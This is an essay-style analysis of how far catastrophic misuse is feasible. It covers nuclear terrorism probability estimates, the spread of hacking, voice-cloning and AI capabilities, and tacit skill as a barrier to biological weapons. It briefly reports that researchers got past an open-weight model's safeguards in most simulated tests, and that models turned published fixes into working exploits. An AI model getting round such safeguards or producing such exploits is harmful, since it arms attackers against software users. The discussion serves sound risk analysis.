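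Mueller's calculation also assumes that the plot ends at the first failure. An arrest may well end it, but a group that loses a recruit can look for another. If the group gets two tries at every barrier, its chance of passing each one rises from 50% to 75%, and its chance of passing all twenty rises to 1 in 315. With three tries, the chance of passing all twenty is about 7%. The real gain would be smaller, since every retry takes time and money and gives the police another opportunity to notice the plot.

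Alternative routes help an attacker for the same reason. Bunn's model includes four routes, but a group uses only one per attempt. If it could try all four in turn, and success on one did not depend on the others, its chance of getting the material would rise from 20% to 57% and its overall chance from 5.6% to 16%.

The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice, too. "Build the bomb" can be one step or ten. If a step has a 50% chance of success and the analyst splits it into two equally likely parts, each part needs a 71% chance to keep the total the same. Someone who has no idea how hard the parts are may write 50% for each, and then the answer depends only on how many steps are listed.

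Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, objects mostly to particular steps on Mueller's list. He argues that a group must complete some of them before it can try to get the material, so the success rate for those steps during an attempt is 100% by definition. He considers others unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country. Mueller also assumed that somebody would notice the stolen material was missing, but in 18 documented seizures of stolen bomb material, nobody had reported it missing.

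The first objection is fair if the question is about groups ready to make an attempt, but for a group starting from nothing, recruiting skilled people is a real barrier that belongs in the calculation. Even if five of Mueller's twenty steps were preconditions and two more were unnecessary, the remaining thirteen at even odds would still give 1 in 8,192. At those odds, the list would have to shrink to about four steps to reach Bunn's figure. The assumed 50% therefore affects the result more than any one entry does.

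Data from a comparable activity can sometimes replace such a guess. For delivering a bomb, Allison looked at drug smuggling. About 275 tons of cocaine a year reached Mexico on the way to the United States, and the authorities seized about 36 tons, or 13%. That suggests much better odds of getting through than one in two. But drug smugglers get constant practice and can carry on after losing a shipment, which a group with a single bomb could not do.

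### Steps that nobody listed

The opposite error is to leave steps out, which amounts to giving them a 100% chance of success. Five steps at 90% each give an overall chance of 59%. If the analyst has overlooked ten more steps, also at 90% each, the correct figure is 21%.

The black market shows how easily this can happen. It is natural to picture a thief who has stolen material and a terrorist group that has money, and to assume that a sale will follow. Bunn points out that the two would first have to find each other, and that each would have reason to fear that the other was a swindler, a killer or a government agent. None of the known cases of stolen material seems to have involved a real buyer. (Competent thieves with real buyers may be the ones nobody caught, as Bunn also notes.)

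A list of steps can make a task look easier than it is if some steps are missing, or harder if the list is long and its numbers are pessimistic guesses. A critic should therefore check what is missing from the list and where its numbers came from.

### Which attackers get through

Chained steps also affect who is likely to succeed. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modeled this for biological risks in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), published in Health Security. In their model, an actor has to pass every step. Powerful actors have a better chance at each step, but there are far fewer of them than weak actors. With a long chain, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds.

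Shortening the chain of steps can quickly shift most of the expected successes from strong actors to weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that each weak actor has a 50% chance of completing each step while the strong actor has a 90% chance. If everyone attempts a twenty-step chain once, the strong actor accounts for about 93% of the expected successes. With fifteen steps, the weak actors account for most of them, and with ten steps, about 97%.

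A tool that makes one step trivial for everyone effectively removes that step from the chain. A claim that ordinary people can't do something because it takes too many steps may therefore stay true through several improvements in tools and then become false fairly suddenly. But these proportions come from invented numbers, and the model doesn't supply the real ones.

### What the quiet decades settle

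No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb. Melley (2017), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, found no consensus among experts about why. In the working paper *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (2016), Brian Jenkins of the think tank RAND called the threat overblown, while John Lauder, a former CIA official, argued that it was growing.

At first sight, the record favours Mueller. If the chance of an attack had been 50% per decade since 2004, there would have been only a 25% chance of two decades without one. On Mueller's odds, two decades without an attack were practically certain. Someone who began undecided between those two views should now be about 80% confident in Mueller's. Garwin's estimate of 20% a year fits the record much worse, since it implies only about a 1 in 70 chance of nineteen years without an attack. Bunn's 29% per decade fits fairly well, because it implies an even chance of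 two decades without one.

But Allison's first forecast applied only if governments kept to their existing course, and they did not. He compares it to President Kennedy's warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, which he says helped bring about the treaties that kept the number down. Allison (2018) asks in the subtitle of *Nuclear Terrorism* whether "we" had beaten the odds or changed them. In its summary of the article, the journal PRISM (2018) credits the campaign against al-Qaeda, the nuclear deal with Iran and a series of Nuclear Security Summits with preventing the future people had feared.

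That may be right, but it makes the 2004 forecast very hard to test. Anderson (2008) described the same difficulty in *The Assumptions Behind the Assumptions in the War on Terror*. Either good defences or a threat that had never been very large could explain the absence of a successful attack on American soil after September 2001.

In his 2018 article, Allison also put the chance of an attack in the decade that began in 2015 at better than even. That decade ended without one too. Prevention is a less convincing explanation this time, because by 2018 he already knew about the measures he praised and still expected an attack.

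We can learn less from the record about Mueller's figures, because they are chances per attempt and few attempts are known. Bunn counted only three to six known attempts to acquire a weapon or material in the fifteen years before his article. If there were six, the probability that all would fail is 71% at Bunn's 5.6% chance of success per attempt, and nearly 100% at one in a million. Applied to six failures, the upper bound from the previous section puts the chance of success per attempt at no more than 39%. The decades without a terrorist nuclear attack therefore count against the most alarming forecasts, but we can't tell from them whether a serious attempt has one chance in twenty or one in a million.

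### Finding the disagreement

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from Mueller's one in three billion to Allison's more than one in two. They treat both figures as yearly, but Mueller's is per attempt and Allison's is for a decade. The gap is still huge when both cover a decade. With Bunn's rate of six attempts a decade, Mueller's higher per-attempt estimate gives about 1 in 175,000, roughly 87,000 times lower than Allison's one in two.

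Downes and Hobbs, of King's College London, think that no number for the risk of nuclear terrorism can mean much. They call it a "virtual risk", meaning there is too little relevant experience to guide even a well-trained analyst. Analysts of nuclear terrorism borrowed event trees from engineering, where engineers can measure how often a part such as a pump fails. Terrorists, however, change their plans in response to security measures. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorist groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed as many civilians. The analyst must also enter the chance that a group will choose a particular route, but that choice depends on the group's whole strategy, which is what the analyst wanted to learn.

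Attackers can learn from failure, just as the defenders in Mueller's argument do, so adaptation does not favour either side of the debate. Bunn warns that attackers may respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons. If Downes and Hobbs are right that nobody has the data to support Bunn's 29%, the same objection applies to Mueller's "vanishingly small" and to the figure of one in a million.

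They would keep the models but use them for a different purpose. Experts who fill in the same tree separately can see which steps they disagree about and then look for evidence on those. Bunn's model is also useful for comparing policies. In one of his examples, better security halves the chance that a theft succeeds, makes black-market purchases less likely to succeed and discourages some attempts. Together, these changes cut the risk over a decade from 29% to 14%. The 29% figure may be badly wrong, but the example shows which inputs a security programme would have to change.

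Some of the disagreements are narrow enough to investigate. Mueller expected that a theft of bomb material would set off a search, while Allison's 18 cases suggest that the owners might not notice. Unannounced inventory checks at the sites that hold such material would provide better evidence on this than another estimate of the overall risk.

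## How a task for experts becomes a task for ordinary people

The probabilities in an event tree apply to the time when they were estimated. Bunn's 40% estimate for the chance of turning stolen material into a bomb would be out of date as soon as someone began selling a part that terrorist groups had struggled to make. Diffusion lowers barriers in several ways, and a claim that a technology is too hard to misuse may hold despite one of them but fail because of another.

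### What lowers which barrier

Once a method is published, other people don't have to rediscover it and it can't be taken back, although they still need equipment and skill to use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey of 1,107 AI tools for biology from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily the public could get it, which suggests that developers were not systematically holding back the riskier ones.

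Falling prices let more people attempt a task and let each person try more often. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone who could afford one attempt in 2017 could afford 200 in 2021.

Kits and standard instruments move skill from the user to the manufacturer. In the mid-1980s, a technician who wanted to copy DNA by the polymerase chain reaction, the method behind many Covid tests, moved tubes by hand between water baths at different temperatures, dozens of times per run. Now the tubes sit in a programmable block that changes temperature automatically. The user still needs the skill to avoid contaminating samples and to read the results correctly.

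Software can package an expert's whole method. A visitor to London with a phone can follow a good route without knowing any of the roughly 25,000 streets that the city's licensed taxi drivers spend years memorising. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so it can reach millions of people within days. This kind of deskilling works best when the whole task happens on a computer.

A service removes the need for skill, because the client pays someone else to do the work. The remaining barriers are money and trust. An honest supplier may refuse or call the police, and a criminal one may swindle the client, as Bunn pointed out about the black market in nuclear material.

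Automation reduces the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. In another project, a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people did. But someone has to buy, install and maintain a robot, so at first automation may only replace the skill barrier with the cost of the equipment and its upkeep.

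AI advice lowers the knowledge barrier because a chatbot can find information, help plan work and suggest why something failed. Chan and colleagues conclude that it has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers. They expect people with some university biology to gain more than complete beginners, because that training helps people ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Lone actors mostly gain information, while an organised group can combine it with its members' skills and equipment. If that is right, AI advice will first help people who were already close to succeeding.

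### A flaw in Java

A case from 2012 shows how quickly several of these mechanisms can follow one another. On 26 August the security company FireEye reported that attackers were exploiting an unpatched flaw in Java, which was then installed on a very large share of the world's computers. The attackers had chosen a narrow set of targets, and finding and exploiting such a flaw took rare skill.

The next day, the developers of Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing network security, added a working version of the attack that people could use without understanding the flaw. By 28 August, within three days of the first public report, the attack was also in Blackhole, a regularly updated kit that its Russian author rented to criminals for about $1,500 a year. According to Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, the author said that such an exploit alone would sell privately for about $100,000.

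Oracle, which owns Java, issued a fix on 30 August, but it closed the flaw only on computers whose owners installed it. In October 2013 Russian police arrested Blackhole's author. Updates to the kit stopped, and its criminal customers moved to rival kits.

In 2012 an expert still had to turn the flaw into a working attack before anyone could share or rent it. AI can now do some of that work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes before they reach users, and a published fix gives clues to the flaw it repairs. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 of computing each. A criminal would still have to find victims and make money from them, but the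 claim that only skilled people can produce such an attack no longer holds for flaws whose fixes are already public.

### Voice cloning

Copying a person's voice took longer to become easy. In 2010 CereProc, a speech company in Edinburgh, built a synthetic voice for the American film critic Roger Ebert, who had lost his own after cancer surgery, using commentaries he had recorded for DVDs. This was specialist work for a single client, and few people had left enough clean recordings for it.

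The amount of speech needed to clone a voice then fell quickly. In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated a system that needed about 20 minutes, but never put it on sale. In April 2017 Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, said its system needed only one minute. Google researchers published a method in 2018 that needed only a few seconds, and in 2019 Corentin Jemine, a master's student in Belgium, released free software based on it. Users of the free version still had to install and run research code, and the results were often rough.

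The company ElevenLabs removed that last barrier in January 2023, when it opened a website that could read any typed text aloud in a voice copied from a short sample. A year later, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Paul Carpenter, a magician whom a political consultant had paid to make the recording, told NBC News that making it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

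The consumer product came about thirteen years after the bespoke voice, and the website came just over six years after Adobe's demonstration. Someone who said in 2016 that ordinary people could not fake a voice would have been right for several years.

How much harm followed is much less clear. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented but that systematic data on its extent are limited. Besides a convincing voice, a fraud also needs a plausible story and a way to collect the money.

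### How fast AI gets cheaper

The research group Epoch AI has measured one of the barriers to AI misuse, the price of using a model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

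The rate varies with the task and with time. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on puzzles based on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. They fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, soon after a model first reached a given score, and two years later they were falling 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. A thousandfold fall takes 2.7 years at 13-fold a year and 4.3 years at 5-fold.

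These are prices for benchmark scores, which Roodman and Bye call an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. Falling prices also matter only where computing cost is the barrier. A price of thirty cents is unlikely to stop anyone from asking a chatbot a question, and a cheaper answer doesn't help someone who lacks a laboratory. The price drop matters far more to someone who wants a model to search millions of lines of code for flaws.

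### How long the best models stay exclusive

Developers of closed models can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this with copies that people run themselves. A useful measure of diffusion is therefore the lag between the best closed models and the open-weight models that match them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the day of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

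The lag in hacking ability is longer. In October 2026, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities and found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two earlier open-weight models that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from narrow tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks without active defenders. The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for the closed model it roughly matched.

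People who download the largest models may not be able to run them at home, because the models need expensive hardware. This delays ordinary users, but not by much. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

All of these lags start when a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The time from first discovery to general access may therefore be longer than these lags. Outsiders can use the extra time to prepare only if the laboratory tells them what it has found.

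### More people reaching a level, and leaders reaching a higher one

It may seem that if the leading companies stay ahead, ordinary people remain safely behind. Pilz, Heim and Brown's model explains why this does not follow. They write the performance p that a developer gets from an investment i in training as

p = f(i),

where f improves over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. If p stays fixed, the investment needed to reach it falls, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. If i stays fixed, the performance it buys rises, which they call the performance effect. Both happen at once. Large companies can stay ahead indefinitely while everybody behind them gets better.

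Whether a claim that ordinary people cannot do something holds depends on the access effect, by which a given level of performance becomes available to more people over time. A small group can carry out a misuse once it reaches the level of performance required, even if the leaders are far ahead by then. If everyone else stays three months behind the leading companies, they can have in three months what only those companies offer today. The group can also avoid the cost of training a model by using one whose weights a developer has released.

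The leading developers are likely to encounter a dangerous capability first, and they can use the time before it spreads to strengthen defences. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. It gave access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but five months is close to the lags that Epoch AI and the British institute measured.

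A head start helps less where defence is slow or difficult. The Firefox tests show that even a finished repair gives little protection until users have it. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that a better model would not be enough to defend against a worse one.

### Barriers that go back up

Misuse that has become easy can become harder again. Oracle's fix made the Java flaw harder to exploit, and the arrest of Blackhole's author made attacks harder for his customers for a time. After people misused ElevenLabs' website within days of its opening, the company limited voice cloning to paying customers, which made anonymous use harder. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that robocalls with AI-generated voices are illegal without the recipient's consent, and later fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million. The ruling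 and the fine raised the risk of punishment but did not make such calls technically harder to produce.

In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer wants before they produce it. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a critical control point because it is the step where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Many screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI design is making that approach less reliable, so these checks will remain a barrier only if screening improves.

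Restrictions on software are harder to maintain once anyone can copy it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and gave selected security partners early access. After the release, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test.

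Diffusion also helps defenders. A small firm that can't afford a security consultant can run the same open-weight model as a criminal and fix the weaknesses it finds. Some defences cost almost nothing, such as a bank no longer accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. A fall in the cost of attacking therefore doesn't directly lead to more successful attacks, and the share of attempts that succeed can fall even as the number of attempts grows.

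### How different barriers age

| Barrier | Usual course | What can change it suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof or physical limit | Stays | A different route to which it does not apply |
| Computing cost | Falls fast | A more efficient method, or a shortage of chips |
| Secrecy | Lasts until the first leak | Publication or theft |
| Skill | Falls unevenly, faster on a computer than at a laboratory bench | A kit, service or robot that takes over the hardest step |
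| Controlled materials | Stay scarce while governments guard them | Theft, a new source or a lapse in security |
| Detection and punishment | Rise and fall with policing | A new law, a major arrest or a move to another country |

People sometimes misclassify a barrier. Many ciphers, for example, depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but nobody has proved that a quick solution is impossible. Such a barrier may last for decades and then fail within a day if someone finds one.

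According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The cost of AI has fallen faster than that, and better methods account for much of the difference. Claims about a fixed calculation that no one can shorten should be judged by the hardware trend, and claims about what an AI model can do should be judged by the faster fall in the cost of AI.

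### Putting a date on a claim

The first step in dating an infeasibility claim is to name the barrier it rests on. The second is to find that barrier's trend. If the barrier is cost, and the cost falls by a constant factor r each year, the number of years until it comes within reach is

T = log(C / B) / log(r),

where C is the cost today and B is what the actor can spend. Suppose a misuse would need $100,000 worth of AI computing and the actor has $1,000. At 13-fold a year the barrier lasts 1.8 years, and at 5-fold it lasts 2.9. If models have only just become capable of the task, the price may fall much faster at first, and the barrier could be gone in little more than a year. Someone relying on the claim should check it again after a year, because the cost of checking too early is small.

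A route to misuse may have several barriers. If each is enough to stop the actor, the route stays closed until the last barrier falls. If there are several routes, the claim that the actor cannot succeed holds only until the first one opens. Suppose one route has barriers that will last two and ten years, and another has barriers that will last four and five. The claim then holds for five years, although an analyst who studied only the first route would have said ten. A claim that success is very unlikely, rather than impossible, can fail sooner, because several partly lowered barriers may together raise the success rate above the stated limit.

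Skill has no price curve, so the timing of checks on a claim about skill has to depend partly on events. The first section's claim that a lone beginner will almost never produce a dangerous virus rests largely on the laboratory skill required. Anyone relying on it should recheck it whenever researchers publish a new trial with beginners or a company starts selling a service or machine that does one of the difficult steps. For claims that depend on controlled materials, the relevant events are thefts, new producers and cuts to security budgets.

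The last step is to write the date of the next check into the claim. For AI and hacking, the result might be:

In December 2026, nobody outside a few companies can download a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones. Recent lags suggest that downloadable models will take four to seven months to match today's closed models. This estimate will need rechecking by April 2027, or as soon as a leading developer releases new weights.

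## Skills that are hard to write down

Many experts who doubt that ordinary people could misuse biology accept that information, tools and services have spread, but argue that ability has not. A difficult technical task takes skills that people learn only through practice or by working beside someone who already has them. A laboratory can train only a few newcomers at a time, and the training takes months. People planning a crime would have trouble getting this training because they have to hide their purpose from anyone who could teach them. So even if a published method or a chatbot's explanation of it reaches many more people, it may barely increase the number who can carry out the task.

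If this is right, a claim that ordinary people lack the skill to misuse a technology can stay true long after everything else they would need has become easy to get. How long it stays true depends on what kind of skill they lack and how else they could get it.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, and a correct explanation would not stop a beginner from falling off. Tacit skills need not be rare, though, since most children who get a bicycle learn to ride it.

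In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists pass on skills that are hard to write down. He followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new laser, first built in Quebec. None succeeded by using only published papers and other written sources. Everyone who got a laser working had learned something crucial from personal contact, and nobody succeeded if their only informant was a go-between who had not built one.

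In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor, a heavy component that stores electric charge, connected to an electrode at the top of the laser. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, but the connecting lead would then be too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

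Anybody could have written that down. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, use a classification that goes back to Collins and calls this weak tacit knowledge: people could put it into words but have not, because they are unable or unwilling to, or because it is impractical. Bodily skill is different, because the learner has to practise even with perfect instructions. Collective tacit knowledge develops when people with different training work together, and no single member of the team has all of it. (Collins himself meant something broader. As Taber (2013) explains in a review of his 2010 book, he located collective knowledge in society as a whole.)

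It can be hard to tell which kind of tacit knowledge is missing. Around 1980, Russian physicists measured how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating and got far better results than anyone in the West. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western scientists did not manage to repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999. Some had suspected the Russians of making the numbers up. A Russian visitor had shown British colleagues how he greased the thread that held the crystal, using oil from his own skin instead of animal fat. The choice of grease is weak tacit knowledge and can be written down in a sentence, but getting the right amount took practice, and the British team needed about another year.

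The visit also convinced them that the result was possible, which gave them a reason to keep trying. News of a success may have some of the same effect on people who learn nothing about the method.

### Weapons laboratories

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that bomb design depends on know-how that older designers pass on to younger ones. If design work stopped and no new generation learned these skills, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to repeat some of the original work.

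In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that the physicists of the Manhattan Project badly misjudged the task, expecting the hard part to be producing the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

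This weakens Bunn and Wier's point that a group with stolen material would avoid most of the work, but does not refute it. Los Alamos had to find out whether a bomb would work at all, and a later group would already know that it does. The 1960s experiment in which young physicists designed a bomb on paper also suggests that a design alone needs far fewer people. Spies gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists still took four years to test a copy. They spent much of that time producing plutonium, so missing know-how explains at most part of the delay.

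The fullest evidence on biological weapons comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former weapons scientists, which she discussed in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union staffed a new facility called Vector with leading virologists, who spent about five years learning weapons work even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans told her that, without such teachers, their programme took about two decades to reach the point where they felt they knew enough about the organisms they worked with. By her count, only these two countries ever succeeded, and only to a limited extent.

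Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, describes a case similar to that of Collins's lasers. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce the weapon. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and they then spent three more years adapting the process to the site. The finished weapon differed from the original.

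Stepnogorsk had money, expert advice and nothing to fear from the police, so its difficulties are a strong reason not to assume that instructions are enough. But it was trying to produce weapons on an industrial scale for a superpower's armed forces, so the five years it took are much weaker evidence of how long someone would need to do something smaller and cruder.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy slows learning further. A covert programme keeps its members apart to limit what each can reveal, but this also stops them from finding colleagues who could solve their problems. Its leaders appoint people they trust, who may not know the work. South Africa's programme put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities because he was loyal to the programme's head.

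Because she thought teams hold knowledge of their own, she also criticised Western governments for paying weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes after the Soviet Union collapsed. The aim was to stop the scientists from selling their skills abroad, but where the important knowledge belonged to a team, the payments kept the team together and preserved its ability to make weapons.

One of her interviews illustrates how to question experts. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters to American politicians and journalists, she asked a Russian weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said that of course it was easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know or someone else they would need to recruit. By the end he conceded that it was not that simple. Former American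 weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

These reversals fit the finding that experts forget how hard the early stages were. But a long list of steps can make almost anything look difficult, as Mueller's twenty barriers did. The scientists were also listing what they would need for the kind of weapon they used to make. Their second answers are probably better than their first, but both are estimates.

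### The "myths" of easy biology

By the early 2000s, synthetic biologists were promising to make living things easier to engineer by building them from standard parts. Security experts took the promise seriously. In 2009 Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, political scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a co-author called the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". They regarded the need for such knowledge as one of the most important barriers to biological weapons.

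Jefferson and her co-authors replied that the field's promises went far beyond what laboratories had achieved. They identified five "myths" in the policy debate: that synthetic biology is making biology easy for terrorists to exploit, that amateur biology clubs could give terrorists knowledge and tools, that cheap DNA will let them create dangerous agents, that they could design radically new ones, and that they want to kill large numbers of people. By "myth" they meant a misleading assumption, and they said they were not denying the threat.

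Some evidence on these skills comes from observers who spent time with beginners. In iGEM, an international competition, student teams spend a few months engineering harmless organisms with help from senior scientists. One student had planned to learn laboratory work but gave up after a few weeks because there was too little time to learn the basics and then use them. Members of an amateur group in Manchester found that the hardest part of a routine DNA test was handling the pipette, the hand-held tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The more experienced among them said the proper technique had taken them weeks to learn.

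This supports the claim that instructions are not enough, but it also suggests that one of the obstacles can be overcome with weeks of practice. That is a barrier for a student with a deadline but much less of one for somebody prepared to spend two years. The evidence also dates from 2014 or earlier, when professional laboratories were still struggling with every stage of building organisms from standard parts, according to Jefferson and colleagues.

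Jefferson and colleagues are unusually frank about motives. They write that synthetic biologists attract support by promising that biology will become easy, and that the same promise frightens people who worry about terrorism. Security experts attract attention and money by describing the danger. Jefferson and colleagues add that sociologists of science, including themselves, tend to stress how complicated everything is because that creates demand for their work.

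### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more money and people than any other terrorist group known to have tried to make biological weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites a Japanese government estimate that the cult had about $1 billion in assets. The cult organised itself like a state, and its science ministry reportedly had over 300 members. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and is said to have joined because the cult's laboratories were better than his university's.

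Aum's weapons work lasted from 1990 to 1995, with interruptions. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek traces its start to the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, then ordered his followers to produce a bacterial toxin. They released the result near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, but nobody fell ill. That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a land purchase. Aum expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

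It started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and made several releases in 1993. Again nobody fell ill, not even members who had accidentally inhaled the material. Neighbours complained about the smell. The police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack two years later.

The cult had been working on chemical weapons at the same time. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). It reports on a study that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led for the center. His team interviewed members of the cult, some of them on death row.

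Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes to the skills they required. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said, whereas a trained chemist making a chemical agent can follow the recipe. The head of the biological programme had studied virology and had little experience with bacteria. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes more generally that expertise with one organism does not carry over to another, so a group that changes organisms after a failure has to start learning again.

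Sceptics see Aum Shinrikyo's failure as close to decisive. The group had a billion dollars, trained scientists and years to work, yet failed to make a single person ill with a biological weapon, so they argue that a lone amateur should have almost no chance. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, is said to have concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

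Others look at why Aum failed. Bleek blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. The leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and they also pursued earthquake machines and plasma guns. A more competent group might make fewer mistakes. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* (2018) treats the cult as evidence that weapons of mass destruction are within a terrorist group's reach. That is true of the sarin but not of anything biological that Aum made. Danzig stressed the cult's persistence and compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette. He said most of them pursue bizarre and sterile ideas, "and then one of those chambers turns out to be loaded".

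Aum's many biological releases are weaker evidence than they seem. Bleek thinks the most plausible explanation for their failure is that the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. If so, the releases all failed for much the same reason and amount to perhaps two failed attempts. The cult's ability to carry out the later stages was never properly tested, although Bleek thinks it would probably have failed at those too. The case does show that money and science degrees are not enough, but it leaves open how a group with the right specialist would do. Aum's 20 victims also show that a group without the skill for one weapon may turn to another.

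### Ways around a missing skill

People who lack a skill can switch to another weapon, or buy an instrument or kit that does the difficult part. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that tools create their own problems. Scientists fill online forums with questions about kits, and one laboratory's solution often fails in another. She also points to Iraq and Libya, which both acquired centrifuges for enriching uranium. The equipment was still in its delivery crates when outsiders found it, because neither country had people who could use it.

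These are good reasons not to equate owning a tool with being able to use it, but they are weaker grounds for predicting that ordinary people will fail. A kit that fails for some users still works for others who could not have managed without it, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to fix the problems customers complain about.

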